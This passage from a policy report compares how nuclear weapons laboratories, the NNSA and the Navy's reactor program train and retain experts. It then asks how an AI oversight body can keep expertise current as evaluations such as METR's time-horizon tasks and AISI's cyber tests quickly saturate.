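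In his 2005 essay, Gusterson compared three generations of weapons scientists. The founders invented the field, and their successors refined the designs through testing. The third generation has had to maintain those designs using computers and smaller experiments. He called this "involution," a term from anthropology for work that grows more elaborate without producing anything fundamentally new.

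Fieldwork is a good way to study status, which personnel offices don't measure. But Gusterson concentrated on one laboratory, and he had campaigned for a nuclear weapons freeze before he studied weapons designers. His account of the third generation is also two decades old. The recruits he described are now senior, and some have built their reputations in laser fusion, where an experiment can still prove a physicist wrong in front of colleagues.

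If he is right about how designers earned their authority, peer review has become less reliable. Without a colleague's test record, reviewers may have to judge by seniority or skill in argument, and neither is a good guide to who is right about a warhead.

### Practice without an order for a weapon

Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the fiscal 2016 defense authorization law. It requires NNSA to exercise all the skills needed to design, certify and produce a nuclear weapon, and to pass direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. The program includes prototypes and flight tests, so a team can take a design from first concept to hardware without a nuclear explosion or an order from the military. It has typically cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

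Design exercises give designers practice they don't get from maintaining old warheads. A designer assessing an aging part works from a design that other people chose, while in an exercise she has to choose among several, and engineers and production staff may tell her that her favorite can't be made. She can also see a whole project through in a few years.

The best independent case for such exercises came before Congress set up the program, so it doesn't show whether the program works. In 2015, a National Academies panel concluded that peer review at the laboratories was healthy but that full design competitions had lapsed. It recommended new competitions, ending in a prototype that would not enter the stockpile.

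Counting prototypes or participants wouldn't show that either. NNSA could give the same unfamiliar problem to designers who had taken part in an exercise and to similar colleagues who hadn't, and have reviewers score the answers without knowing who wrote them. This would show whether practice improves designers' reasoning, though without a nuclear test nobody could be sure that the best-reasoned answer was correct.

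### Enough people, but not in the middle

The Energy Department's contractor workforce for nuclear weapons fell from about 52,000 in fiscal 1992 to 26,000 in fiscal 2003. In 1999 the Chiles Commission, which Congress had set up to examine the loss of weapons expertise, warned that retirements could soon make it hard for the department to ensure that the weapons were safe and reliable.

In a 2005 follow-up, GAO counted about 10,200 contractor employees with critical skills, including technicians as well as scientists and engineers. About 37 percent were older than 51, which GAO described as at or near retirement age. That share was only somewhat higher than the roughly 30 percent that would be over 51 in a workforce with evenly spread ages and careers from 30 to 60, and most of the employees had many years left.

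GAO concluded that recruitment and retention were generally effective. From fiscal 2000 to 2003, the eight sites hired on average 69 percent more critically skilled people than they lost, early enough for many newcomers to finish training before the expected retirements. Almost all of the 20 managers GAO interviewed thought their sites had the skills they needed and could keep them. But these managers were judging their own programs, and the hiring figures show only that the sites had enough people. GAO didn't test whether the newcomers could do the work the veterans did.

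Later evidence on staffing is mixed. GAO found in 2024 that the contractors had generally met their planned staffing levels from fiscal 2018 to 2022, and Los Alamos alone hired more than 3,300 people in 2021 and 2022. But the 2022 RAND study that McAllister cites found few mid-career people in many parts of the nuclear enterprise. Graduates hired between 2000 and 2003 would have been in their forties by then, so they should have helped fill that gap. Either many had left, or the strong hiring of those years didn't last.

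The number of contractor employees has kept growing. GAO reported around 55,000 in 2024 and about 59,000 in July 2026. Its October 2026 figure of 70,000 must come from a broader count, since the sites can't have added 11,000 people in three months.

It is unclear how many more scientists the laboratories need. In 2024 NNSA finished a 20-year plan for its scientific facilities and asked the contractors what extra staff they would need. According to GAO, they estimated that the staff would cost $1.2 billion a year, or $24 billion in total. This was more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional scientific staff, programs and facilities combined. NNSA officials doubted the figures, and the laboratories had interpreted the question in different ways, so NNSA left the estimate out of the plan. When GAO reviewed the plan two years later, NNSA had ranked 46 investments in facilities but still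 hadn't analyzed its staffing needs. It has since outlined steps to do so.

### What contractor operation allows

The government owns the weapons laboratories, but companies and groups that include universities run them under contract. A designer at Livermore or Los Alamos therefore works for the contractor, not the civil service. The contractor can consider what other employers pay when setting her salary and doesn't have to follow the federal pay scale. Federal hiring freezes don't apply to her job.

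Contractors still answer to NNSA, which funds them and reviews the salaries and benefits they offer. They need its approval to add some benefits, such as paid paternity leave, and they told GAO that slow approvals could put them at a disadvantage. GAO also found that NNSA didn't collect exit survey results or data on how long certain posts took to fill, although both would help it judge whether a contractor needed to offer more.

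Part of a contractor's bonus has depended on keeping critical skills, which gives managers a reason to care about training even when a warhead deadline is close. But a change of contractor can lead employees to leave. When the Energy Department put the Los Alamos contract out for bids in the mid-2000s, officials feared that employees would retire early if the new contractor had no link to the University of California system. In response, NNSA added protections for current workers to the terms for bidders.

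The contractor model seems to have worked reasonably well for recruiting. It is hard to say how much pay contributed, because the laboratories also offer unusual equipment and problems that physicists can't work on anywhere else. The model doesn't help the government hire people who can check the contractors' work.

### The federal overseers

NNSA's own employees are civil servants. The 2025 hiring freeze exempted national security posts, but the agency made little use of the exemption. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog article based on GAO's October report, says that NNSA hired 35 people in the four quarters of the freeze while 256 left. Hiring had peaked in 2024 at 95 people in a single quarter.

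NNSA made no formal layoffs, though Bureaucracy Times reports that 45 of the 669 departures since fiscal 2023 were involuntary. Deferred resignation was taken by 112 NNSA employees, the same number as at the NRC, 84 of whom retired. The offer was supposed to exclude national security posts. NNSA rejected some applications, but GAO didn't establish which posts it had treated as eligible.

The fall from 1,991 employees to 1,755 affected the most important posts more than the rest. GAO names nuclear engineers and contract specialists among the occupations affected. Bureaucracy Times reports a loss of 63 people in engineering and architecture since fiscal 2023.

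| Part of NNSA's federal workforce | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Environment, safety and health office | 24% |
| Management and budget office | 22% |
| Nevada field office | 21% |
| Los Alamos field office | 18% |
| Y-12 field office | 15% |
| All mission-critical occupations | 14% |
| Whole workforce | 12% |

Officials told GAO that they had cut back some oversight, including oversight of nuclear material security. One field office had lost about 40 percent of the staff who do that work. NNSA hopes to make up for some of the losses with AI and other technology, but its officials said that restrictions on classified work and a lack of staff expertise limit the use of these tools.

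Congress had increased the account that pays most of NNSA's federal staff from $475 million to $525 million, so lack of money doesn't explain the fall. NNSA was already short of people before the freeze. One of its own studies had found that it needed 2,369 full-time positions, and in 2024 GAO found that the agency's budget plans through fiscal 2026 were about 200 positions below that. NNSA had begun to plan its workforce more carefully that year, but GAO reports that the agency stopped doing so in 2025 in response to presidential directives.

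Another attempt to keep staff achieved little for a similar reason. On GAO's recommendation, NNSA built a tool to track how its offices responded to complaints in the annual survey of federal employees. NNSA finished the tool in October 2025, and GAO marked the recommendation as carried out, but the administration had already canceled that year's survey.

The overseers' workload is likely to keep growing. For fiscal 2027, NNSA asked for 10 percent more for federal salaries and 35 percent more for weapons work than in the previous year's regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The weapons increase falls to about 13 percent after counting the $3.9 billion that the weapons programs also received from a separate law in fiscal 2026. NNSA would still need to hire quickly just to get back to its 2024 staffing, and many of its new engineers would be overseeing contractors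 who know far more about the work than they do.

### Whether new warheads restore skills

Livermore is designing the W87-1 and Los Alamos the W93, a planned submarine warhead. In these programs, unlike in an exercise, the military sets requirements, funding depends on meeting deadlines, and the plants have to manufacture what the designers draw. The trouble with Fogbank and the return of pit production suggest that people recover manufacturing skills when they have to make something that passes inspection.

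The case that warhead programs restore designers' judgment is weaker. A designer learns a lot about compromise and working with engineers, but the program ends without the nuclear test that would show whether her central predictions were right. Warhead programs are also slow. If one takes a dozen years, a designer will work on two or three in a career, and may spend most of her time on a small part of each. Much of the recent hiring is for construction and production, so a growing workforce doesn't necessarily include many more people who could lead a design.

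Critics object that keeping designers busy can itself become a reason to build weapons. Supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead did argue in the 2000s, among other reasons for the project, that designing it would exercise skills the country was losing. NNSA had Livermore and Los Alamos compete to design the warhead, and Livermore won in 2007. Congress then refused to pay for further development, so the country didn't build the weapon, but the designers had already gotten some practice from the competition.

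Training alone can't justify a new warhead, because there are cheaper ways to train people. GAO cites NNSA estimates that current modernization programs cost from about $100 million to $28 billion each. At $100 million a year, which is more than the Stockpile Responsiveness Program has usually received, $28 billion would pay for 280 years of practice designs. Designers can also keep some of their skills by working out what another country's weapons could do, or by helping inspectors verify that a warhead has been dismantled.

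Even a practice design might create some pressure to build. A team that has spent three years on a prototype will probably believe in it, and officials who want a new weapon will have a proposal ready. Congress can resist this pressure when it controls development funding separately, as the Reliable Replacement Warhead shows. Resisting would be harder if only the designers could tell Congress whether the old warheads still worked, because they would also have a new one to offer.

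## How the US naval reactor program trains its own experts

Trainees in the US Navy's reactor program practice on working reactors, so they soon find out when they have misjudged something, as weapons designers did before nuclear testing stopped. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports in its official handbook that more than 158,000 operators have qualified since 1952, or about 2,200 a year. Enlisted operators sign up for six years, according to *Superior Training and Opportunity* (2008), an unofficial guide for recruits. They may leave afterward, so the Navy renews most of its expertise by continually training new operators. It relies on long careers mainly for a smaller group of engineers and commanders.

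### From recruit to operator

Enlisted operators start as high school graduates who have volunteered and scored well on tests of mechanical aptitude and intelligence. Officers start with a college degree and some technical training. The table shows what each group does next.

| Stage | Enlisted operator | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| "A" School | Mathematics and the equipment of one specialty; length varies | Not needed |
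| Nuclear Power School | 24 weeks at first-year college level | 24 weeks at graduate level |
| Training reactor | About six months | About six months |
| First ship | Qualifies again on that ship's reactor plant | Qualifies again on that ship's reactor plant |
| Later career | Qualifies for harder jobs; may return to teach | Engineer's exam at headquarters; three-month course before command |

Students at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina, spend 40 to 45 hours a week in class and another 10 to 25 studying, according to the Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *Nuclear Power School*. That comes to 1,200 to 1,680 hours over 24 weeks. The first class, in 1956, had six officers and 14 enlisted men. The command now has more than 3,600 students and 480 staff, according to its *History*.

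Students then learn to run a real reactor, either on a moored training ship in Charleston or at a land-based plant in New York. Instructors watch them operate it normally and respond to practice emergencies. An officer has to learn every job in the plant, including the enlisted ones, before qualifying to supervise it. This training is expensive. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes a request for $92 million to operate and maintain the New York reactor, which the program also uses to test new equipment. Training there stopped for several years while the program refueled and overhauled the plant.

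The two main courses take up at least 48 weeks of an enlisted sailor's six years, or about 15 percent. Even without "A" School, that is roughly twice the share of time that an IAEA inspector who stays seven years spends in initial training. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, by Krahn, a former engineer at the program's headquarters, reports that about 10 percent of students failed academically, with a lower rate among officers. The figure is probably decades old, because the undated paper names Westinghouse as the operator of a laboratory that Fluor now runs. Krahn adds that the program dropped no officer without the director's personal approval, so that the director could find out whether the student or the training had failed.

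Operators who pass at the training reactor must qualify again aboard ship before they can run the reactor there. They take written and oral exams and show that they can do the job, so a second set of examiners can catch what the first set missed. Lectures and emergency drills continue after they qualify, and they must qualify for each more demanding job they move to.

Officers also have to pass written and oral exams at headquarters before they can run a ship's engineering department. Years later, before taking command of a nuclear-powered ship, they return for a three-month course that senior headquarters engineers teach. The exams at the end are harder than the earlier ones, and the director decides who passes. Officers have a limited time to reach each level, and those who fail must leave the program permanently.

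People have a strong reason to cheat on these exams because so much depends on them. In 2014 a sailor at the Charleston training site reported that a colleague had offered to share the answers to a qualification exam. The Navy found that enlisted instructors there had been sharing answers for at least seven years, and it moved to expel at least 34 sailors. Some of the cheaters may have known the material well enough to pass honestly, but the Navy could no longer tell from their scores. Oral exams and drills are harder to cheat on because the examiner can ask follow-up questions, but they take more of the examiner's time.

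### Choosing the officers

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program from its start in the late 1940s until 1982, and he personally interviewed every officer who applied. The current director still interviews hundreds of candidates, according to *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026).

The earlier stages of the selection process were better designed than the famous final interview. The program's deputy manager from 1960 to 1963 described them in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Each candidate first saw three members of Rickover's staff, who wrote separate assessments and couldn't compare notes until they had finished. This kept one confident interviewer from swaying the other two.

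In one case, all three interviewers doubted a carrier officer whose performance reports were uniformly outstanding. The deputy manager called a commanding officer who had written one of the reports. The commanding officer admitted he had seen little of the man and hadn't thought much of what he saw. He had given the top rating anyway because he assumed the man couldn't have reached such a senior post without earning it.

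Rickover's own interviews were much harsher. He shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair so that the person kept sliding forward, according to Williams's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2026). Rickover told a senior colleague that he had half an hour at most to learn whether someone would lie, bluff or panic under pressure.

Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), has a foreword by a submarine officer who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s. The officer thought that Rickover's interviews of candidates were capricious and served to establish his dominance, and that the people Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. The deputy manager disagreed and described cases in which Rickover noticed something the staff had missed.

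The program's results can't show whether Rickover's interviews identified the best candidates, because he didn't train a comparison group of people he had rejected. His staff had already screened the candidates, so he could have chosen among them at random and still gotten excellent officers. Hilger, a submarine officer born after Rickover retired, writes that the interview with the director is no longer such an ordeal. The program has kept its safety record since then, so the ordeal, including the chair with shortened legs, probably wasn't essential.

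### One office from design to disposal

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the program, is responsible for each reactor from the first research to the disposal of the spent fuel. It also selects and trains the reactor operators and controls their assignments, so it can't plausibly blame another agency when something goes wrong.

Having one office do all this also helps its engineers learn. When a ship's fuel is spent, the program examines it in Idaho and compares its condition with what the designers predicted. The designers may have to wait decades to find out how accurate their predictions were.

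This arrangement began as a way around bureaucratic opposition. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology. If one refused him something, he could reply that it was a priority for the other, according to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*.

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, as Rickover's long tenure was ending. The order preserved Rickover's dual role for his successors by requiring one person to direct the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must be qualified by technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, though the Navy and Energy secretaries can agree to shorten or extend it.

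A president can normally revoke an executive order, but Congress protected this one by law in 1984. The director later also became a deputy administrator of NNSA under *50 USC 2406*, which keeps the order in force "until changed by law." In December 2025 Congress placed the text in the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces.

Rickover thought that nobody could master a nuclear job in the Navy's usual tour of three or four years, so he got his engineering officers' tours extended. This ruined their chances of promotion, because the Navy expected engineers to rotate through several fields. Some resigned and stayed on as civilians, and others left the program. The order protects only the director's eight-year term, and not every director serves it in full. Admirals Bowman and Donald did, but Admiral Richardson left after three years.

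### A headquarters that can argue with its contractors

Contractors do much of the program's design and manufacturing. Krahn distinguishes two ways for a government office to supervise them. Under "management oversight," which he thought was the Energy Department's usual approach, officials rely on the contractor for technical judgment. Under "technical direction," government engineers know enough to find the weaknesses in a contractor's proposal and insist on a better one. Naval Reactors uses technical direction, so its engineers have to be as good as the contractor's best.

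Krahn describes how new headquarters engineers became experts. In their first six months, they took a course in naval nuclear systems, with homework and tests. After six to twelve months in the office, they went to a school at the Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, for a full graduate curriculum in nuclear engineering. Engineers from the laboratory taught most of the courses alongside their usual work, which kept the material current. Students finished by designing a reactor on paper, including the safety calculations. They then spent three weeks working shifts at a training reactor and two weeks at a shipyard.

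An engineer who did well eventually received signature authority, the right to approve certain proposals on behalf of Naval Reactors, and was personally answerable for the ones she signed. Suppose a contractor wanted to inspect a pump less often. An engineer who had designed a reactor could work out what would happen if the pump failed between inspections, while an official who knew only the rules could just check whether the contractor had filled in the right forms.

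The first tour, of two to five years, served as a trial, and engineers who didn't make progress had to leave afterward. The Department of Energy says it still recruits most of the program's federal civilians from military engineers who have completed five years of on-the-job training. Naval Reactors has thus trained most of its own senior staff since the 1960s. Krahn considers this an advantage once an organization is strong enough technically. But people who learned everything in one place may also share its mistakes, and the safety exams at headquarters can't correct a false belief that the examiners hold too.

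Headquarters also posts representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers. According to Krahn, future representatives first work in several headquarters divisions, then spend one or two years as assistants at a field office and pass exams specific to the site. After running a field office, they usually return to a senior job in Washington. The program's top managers therefore include people who have watched contractors at work, while officials who have spent their careers in Washington may know only what contractors report.

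The contractors tend to stay for decades. Electric Boat built the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, and still builds submarines. Krahn writes that most contracts went to a single supplier after tough negotiation. Contractors seldom changed key people without talking to headquarters, which warned them early of cutbacks. These practices helped both sides keep experts when budgets fell, but relying on a single supplier left the government with few alternatives if that supplier performed badly or charged too much.

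### Responsibility, bad news and knowing why

Rickover believed that responsibility always belongs to individuals. "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," he said. In one example from Yang, corrosion fouled some reactor valves, and Rickover held four people responsible: the officer in charge of valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the officer managing the submarine project, and the officer overseeing the work site.

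Each of the four might leave the checking to the others. Rickover dealt with this danger by blaming all of them. Because four people had to understand the valves, the program could also lose one of them without losing the knowledge, a benefit he may not have intended. On the IAEA's scale for how difficult someone is to replace, a post whose holder shares her knowledge with three colleagues at the same site would rate no higher than a 3.

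Rickover also made sure that bad news reached him. His representatives at shipyards and factories sent him weekly reports that only he read, and people there called the representatives "Rickover's spies," according to the foreword to Duncan's history. Every night he took home copies of everything his staff had typed that day, including drafts.

Accounts differ on how freely people could speak. Yang writes that anyone could challenge anyone else, including Rickover, on a technical matter. According to the foreword, Rickover claimed to enjoy professional argument but got rid of people who forgot who was in charge. Both accounts may be true if he welcomed technical corrections but resented challenges to his authority. In any case, he didn't depend on managers to report their own mistakes, because the representatives who reported on the managers didn't work for them.

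Some of these channels are still in use. Hilger describes local representatives who inspect a submarine's engine room and list its deficiencies, and the captain and engineer must act on every item within 24 hours. A crew can also contact Naval Reactors directly about a reactor problem. Problems with other equipment have to go through the squadron, which can take much longer. In Krahn's time, headquarters often answered crews' reactor questions by telephone and confirmed every approval in writing within a day.

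The third principle is that operators must know why a procedure works as well as what to do. Hilger explains that crews normally follow procedures word for word and ask for guidance if they can't. But submarines often have to keep radio silence, so the crew may be unable to ask anyone. If nobody can answer, Hilger says, they do whatever is safest and suggest a correction to the procedure later. An operator who had memorized the steps without understanding them wouldn't know which action was safest.

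This kind of understanding might have helped the people who made Fogbank notice that purer ingredients could be a problem. But it helps only if the explanation is correct, and the program's reactors give operators and designers many more chances to discover a wrong one.

Rickover was much less careful about replacing himself. According to the foreword, he meant to stay for life and removed anyone who started to look like a successor. The Navy had to force him out at 82. The program survived, probably because he had been more willing to train replacements for other people than for himself. By the early 1990s, four recent Chiefs of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officers, had trained in the program.

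### What the safety record proves

Williams, who heads NNSA, wrote in July 2026 that American nuclear-powered ships had traveled more than 179 million miles without a reactor accident or a radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. He is a former submarine officer and helps oversee the program, so he isn't a neutral source. The record doesn't include the losses of Thresher and Scorpion, two nuclear-powered submarines that sank with everyone aboard in the 1960s, because the Navy doesn't count either as a reactor accident.

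Much of the supporting evidence also comes from the program itself. Program employees prepared the latest annual environmental report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), and the program's director approved it. However, the Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have done their own surveys, which the program says found no discernible effect on the environment. A serious release near a port would also be hard to hide.

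The record is still impressive. By the end of 2024 the program had run reactors for more than 7,600 reactor-years. If the true accident rate were one in 2,500 reactor-years, the chance of getting this far without an accident would be only about 5 percent. But with 97 reactors running, that rate would mean an accident about every 26 years. The record is therefore strong evidence against a high accident rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to zero.

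The good safety record isn't entirely due to training either. The program describes its reactors as small, fairly simple and inherently stable, and says they can adjust to changes in operating conditions without immediate action by the crew. Even a moderately trained crew might have a good record with such a reactor. A better test of training would be to compare how often crews make small mistakes on ships of the same class, where the crews scored differently on their exams. The Navy presumably has this information.

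### Short of staff and new designs

The program has to compete with other employers for people. It offers recruits entry bonuses and special duty pay, and the Navy has long paid bonuses to trained nuclear officers who agree to stay. These payments suggest that pride in the work alone doesn't keep as many people as the Navy needs. Houston told senators in April 2026 that it was getting harder to attract well-qualified civilians and contractors because employers across the economy wanted the same experts.

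Naval Reactors averaged 230 federal civilian employees in fiscal 2025, 16 fewer than its approved level. That shortage of about 6.5 percent is mild compared with the losses elsewhere at NNSA, but a small headquarters may depend on one or two people for an entire subject. The fiscal 2027 request would restore staffing to 246 and roughly triple the training budget, to $1.9 million, though part of that increase only replaces money left over from earlier years.

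The more serious weakness is in design. The Department of Energy reports a 22-year gap, the longest in the program's history, between the propulsion plant for the Columbia class of missile submarines and the one for the next attack submarine. It warns that skills such as designing a reactor core would be difficult to rebuild if lost. The usual exams and drills don't solve this, because they mostly teach people to run and judge existing reactors.

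To give its designers real work before the next submarine, the program plans to put some of that submarine's technology into a future batch of Virginia-class submarines. This work resembles the practice designs at the weapons laboratories, except that the Navy will be able to use the results. It should also give designers better feedback, because crews will find out whether the new equipment works.

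Maintenance skills seem to have survived a long break. The program recently refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines after nearly 15 years without refueling any of that class, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. Houston credits expertise that several generations of staff built up and passed on. The program had also refueled the New York training reactor in the meantime, so some of the skills had been used recently.

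### Which conditions the culture depends on

Krahn hoped the rest of the Energy Department would copy the program. He accepted that the department might need different procedures but thought the same approach to choosing and qualifying people would work. Naval Reactors has been part of NNSA since 2000, but NNSA still struggles to staff its oversight of the weapons contractors, so belonging to the same agency evidently isn't enough to spread the culture.

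Military authority is much of the reason the Navy can train operators as it does. The Navy can hold a sailor to her six years and order her to a particular ship, so it gets some use out of the long training. Its authority also makes the exams more consequential. A submarine officer whom Rickover turned down could expect never to command a nuclear submarine, while a civilian who fails an agency's exam can look for a better-paid job. This authority matters less at headquarters, where civilian engineers have always been free to resign. Krahn thought people would stay in such jobs if the jobs were attractive and prestigious.

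The program's engineers can order contractors to make changes because the program pays for the work and is the contractors' only customer for naval reactors. A regulator such as the NRC can refuse a license, but the reactor company still decides what to build. If a regulator trained its staff to the same level, they would ask better questions, but they couldn't direct the company's work in the same way.

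Most countries also wouldn't want a civilian regulator to have that much control, since it would be judging reactors it had helped design. Naval Reactors has avoided obvious harm from this conflict of interest, perhaps because its crews live beside the reactors and its leaders have believed from the start that one serious accident could end the nuclear navy.

Steady orders have mattered more to designers and builders than to operators. By Yang's count, the Navy has built at least one reactor a year since the 1950s, which has kept suppliers in practice. But the 22-year gap shows that building many copies of a few designs doesn't keep people good at designing new ones.

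The Navy could train so many operators in the same way because the technology changed slowly. A 1966 Navy brochure in the GG Archives' *Sailor With A Future* describes 24 weeks of school followed by a second phase of 26 weeks, which is almost exactly the sequence used today. Virginia-class reactors should last 33 years without refueling, so an instructor can teach from her own experience at sea long after she comes ashore.

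The headquarters culture, however, took shape when the technology was new and nobody knew which design would work. Rickover had one company develop a reactor cooled by water and another develop one cooled by liquid metal. His staff had no established course to take, so he had each of them submit a plan for 854 hours of study, or about 16 hours a week for a year. According to Clare's *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (2026), naval crews learned on a full-scale prototype of the Nautilus reactor while the submarine was still being built.

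Rickover's methods also worked on a civilian project. The Atomic Energy Commission put him in charge of building a power plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in December 1957. The project was a limited test of whether his methods work outside the US Navy, because he ran it himself and still had government backing. Australia will provide another limited test when its sailors train in the American program to operate Virginia-class submarines, since they too will serve in a navy and use an American design.

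A civilian body without the Navy's advantages could still require its staff to learn the technology in depth, test them regularly, post them where the work is done, and make them sign for their decisions. Naval Reactors did most of this before it had a fleet. But a civilian body would have to persuade people to accept demanding exams and long hours of study when they could leave at any time.

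## Expertise when the technology keeps changing

The US Navy has taught reactor operators on almost the same schedule since the 1960s because its reactors have changed slowly. An organization in that position mainly has to avoid losing valid knowledge when staff leave. An AI oversight body has to do this too, but it must also replace its staff's knowledge as it goes out of date. Suppose an evaluator spends months learning to test whether an AI model can help someone break into a computer network. If the next model behaves differently, part of what she learned will no longer apply.

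The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time. For an overseer, the frontier is moving if it advances fast enough to make staff members' knowledge out of date before they leave, and static, or close to it, if they leave first.

### How much an organization must relearn

An invented formula shows how much this difference matters. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from the research literature.

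next year's useful expertise = K(1 − a)(1 − d) + H

K is the useful expertise the organization has now, and a is attrition. The obsolescence rate, d, is the share of its technical knowledge that stops being useful in a year because the technology has changed. H is the expertise it adds during the year by hiring or by retraining current staff.

Suppose K is 100 units and attrition is 12 percent, about the NRC's rate in fiscal 2025. If 2 percent of the knowledge goes out of date each year, the organization keeps 100 × 0.88 × 0.98 = 86 units and must add about 14 to stay level. If 50 percent goes out of date, it keeps 44 and must add 56. Both obsolescence rates are assumptions chosen to show the contrast.

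| Assumed obsolescence rate | Expertise left after a year | Needed to return to 100 | Needed if attrition were 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86 | 14 | 8 |
| 12% | 77 | 23 | 17 |
| 26% | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 50% | 44 | 56 | 53 |

By this measure, the frontier starts to move when the obsolescence rate reaches 12 percent, the same as the attrition rate. The 26 percent row describes an organization in which half the knowledge becomes obsolete at 2 percent a year and half at 50 percent. An AI oversight body is probably closer to that mix than to either extreme.

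At an obsolescence rate of 50 percent, 44 of the 56 lost units of expertise belonged to people who stayed. Replacing everyone who leaves would therefore recover only a small part of the loss, so most of the work is retraining. If the organization added only 14 units a year, its expertise would fall to 58 units after one year and 40 after two, and would eventually settle at 25, even if its headcount stayed the same.

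Halving attrition reduces the expertise needed by 43 percent in the slow case but only 5 percent in the fast one. The 5 percent figure probably understates the value of keeping people at an AI body, because the formula leaves out how hard each unit of expertise is to add. An experienced evaluator may learn how a new model behaves in weeks, while a newcomer has to learn the whole job. An AI body should probably keep its staff more for how quickly they can learn than for what they know today.

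A long apprenticeship also makes less sense for knowledge that goes out of date quickly. If knowledge becomes obsolete at 2 percent a year, 92 percent of what a recruit learned is still useful four years later, compared with only about 6 percent at a rate of 50 percent a year. A recruit who spent five years becoming competent in the details of current models would find most of the early lessons obsolete by the time she finished.

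### How quickly AI tests go out of date

It is easier to tell when an evaluator's tests have gone out of date than when the rest of their expertise has. METR, a nonprofit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert would take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate this time for each task, then fit a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The method needs some tasks that the system fails, because otherwise researchers can't tell how much further its abilities extend.

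METR has had trouble keeping enough hard tasks in its benchmark. On January 22, 2026, METR (2026) noted that its estimates were becoming less certain "as our benchmark begins to saturate," meaning that AI systems were solving most of the tasks. A week later, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

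METR published its next major update in November, less than ten months after the expansion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. As recently as March, no task in METR's set was longer than 30 hours.

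The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its hacking tests. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

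The longest task in this AISI set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

The revised trend matters to anyone deciding how hard to make the next test. Suppose the longest task in a new test is 16 times as long as the tasks that models can complete now. Models would have to double their time horizon four times to reach it, which would take 32 months at AISI's first estimate but only about 19 months at its second. The revision between November and February would therefore have shortened the test's expected life by more than a year. To make the test last one doubling longer, the planner has to write tasks twice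 as long and pay experts for twice as many hours to time them, so the cost of a test grows much faster than its useful life.

### Whether the tests exaggerate the change

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that METR's tasks look too easy only because METR counts a 50 percent chance of success as enough. He argues that the same tasks would still be hard for the best models if METR required 80 or 95 percent. This is a fair point about METR's tasks, and an overseer may care a lot about reliability. But AISI requires 80 percent, and the newest models still reached the limit of its tests.

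A more serious objection is that tests favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the tests with records of AI use inside companies. He finds that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for problems such as impossible tasks. The task lengths projected from METR's results are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a body that watches test scores will overestimate how quickly its picture of real AI work has become outdated.

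Even so, the companies' own records show fast change by nuclear standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Someone relying in October on a careful study from March would have underestimated the agents' success rates by half or more.

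Outsiders also seem to know the speed of AI progress better than its current level. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for planning, because the doubling time determines how long a new test will last. However, the doubling time could itself be wrong if METR used stronger experts to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler raised but couldn't check.

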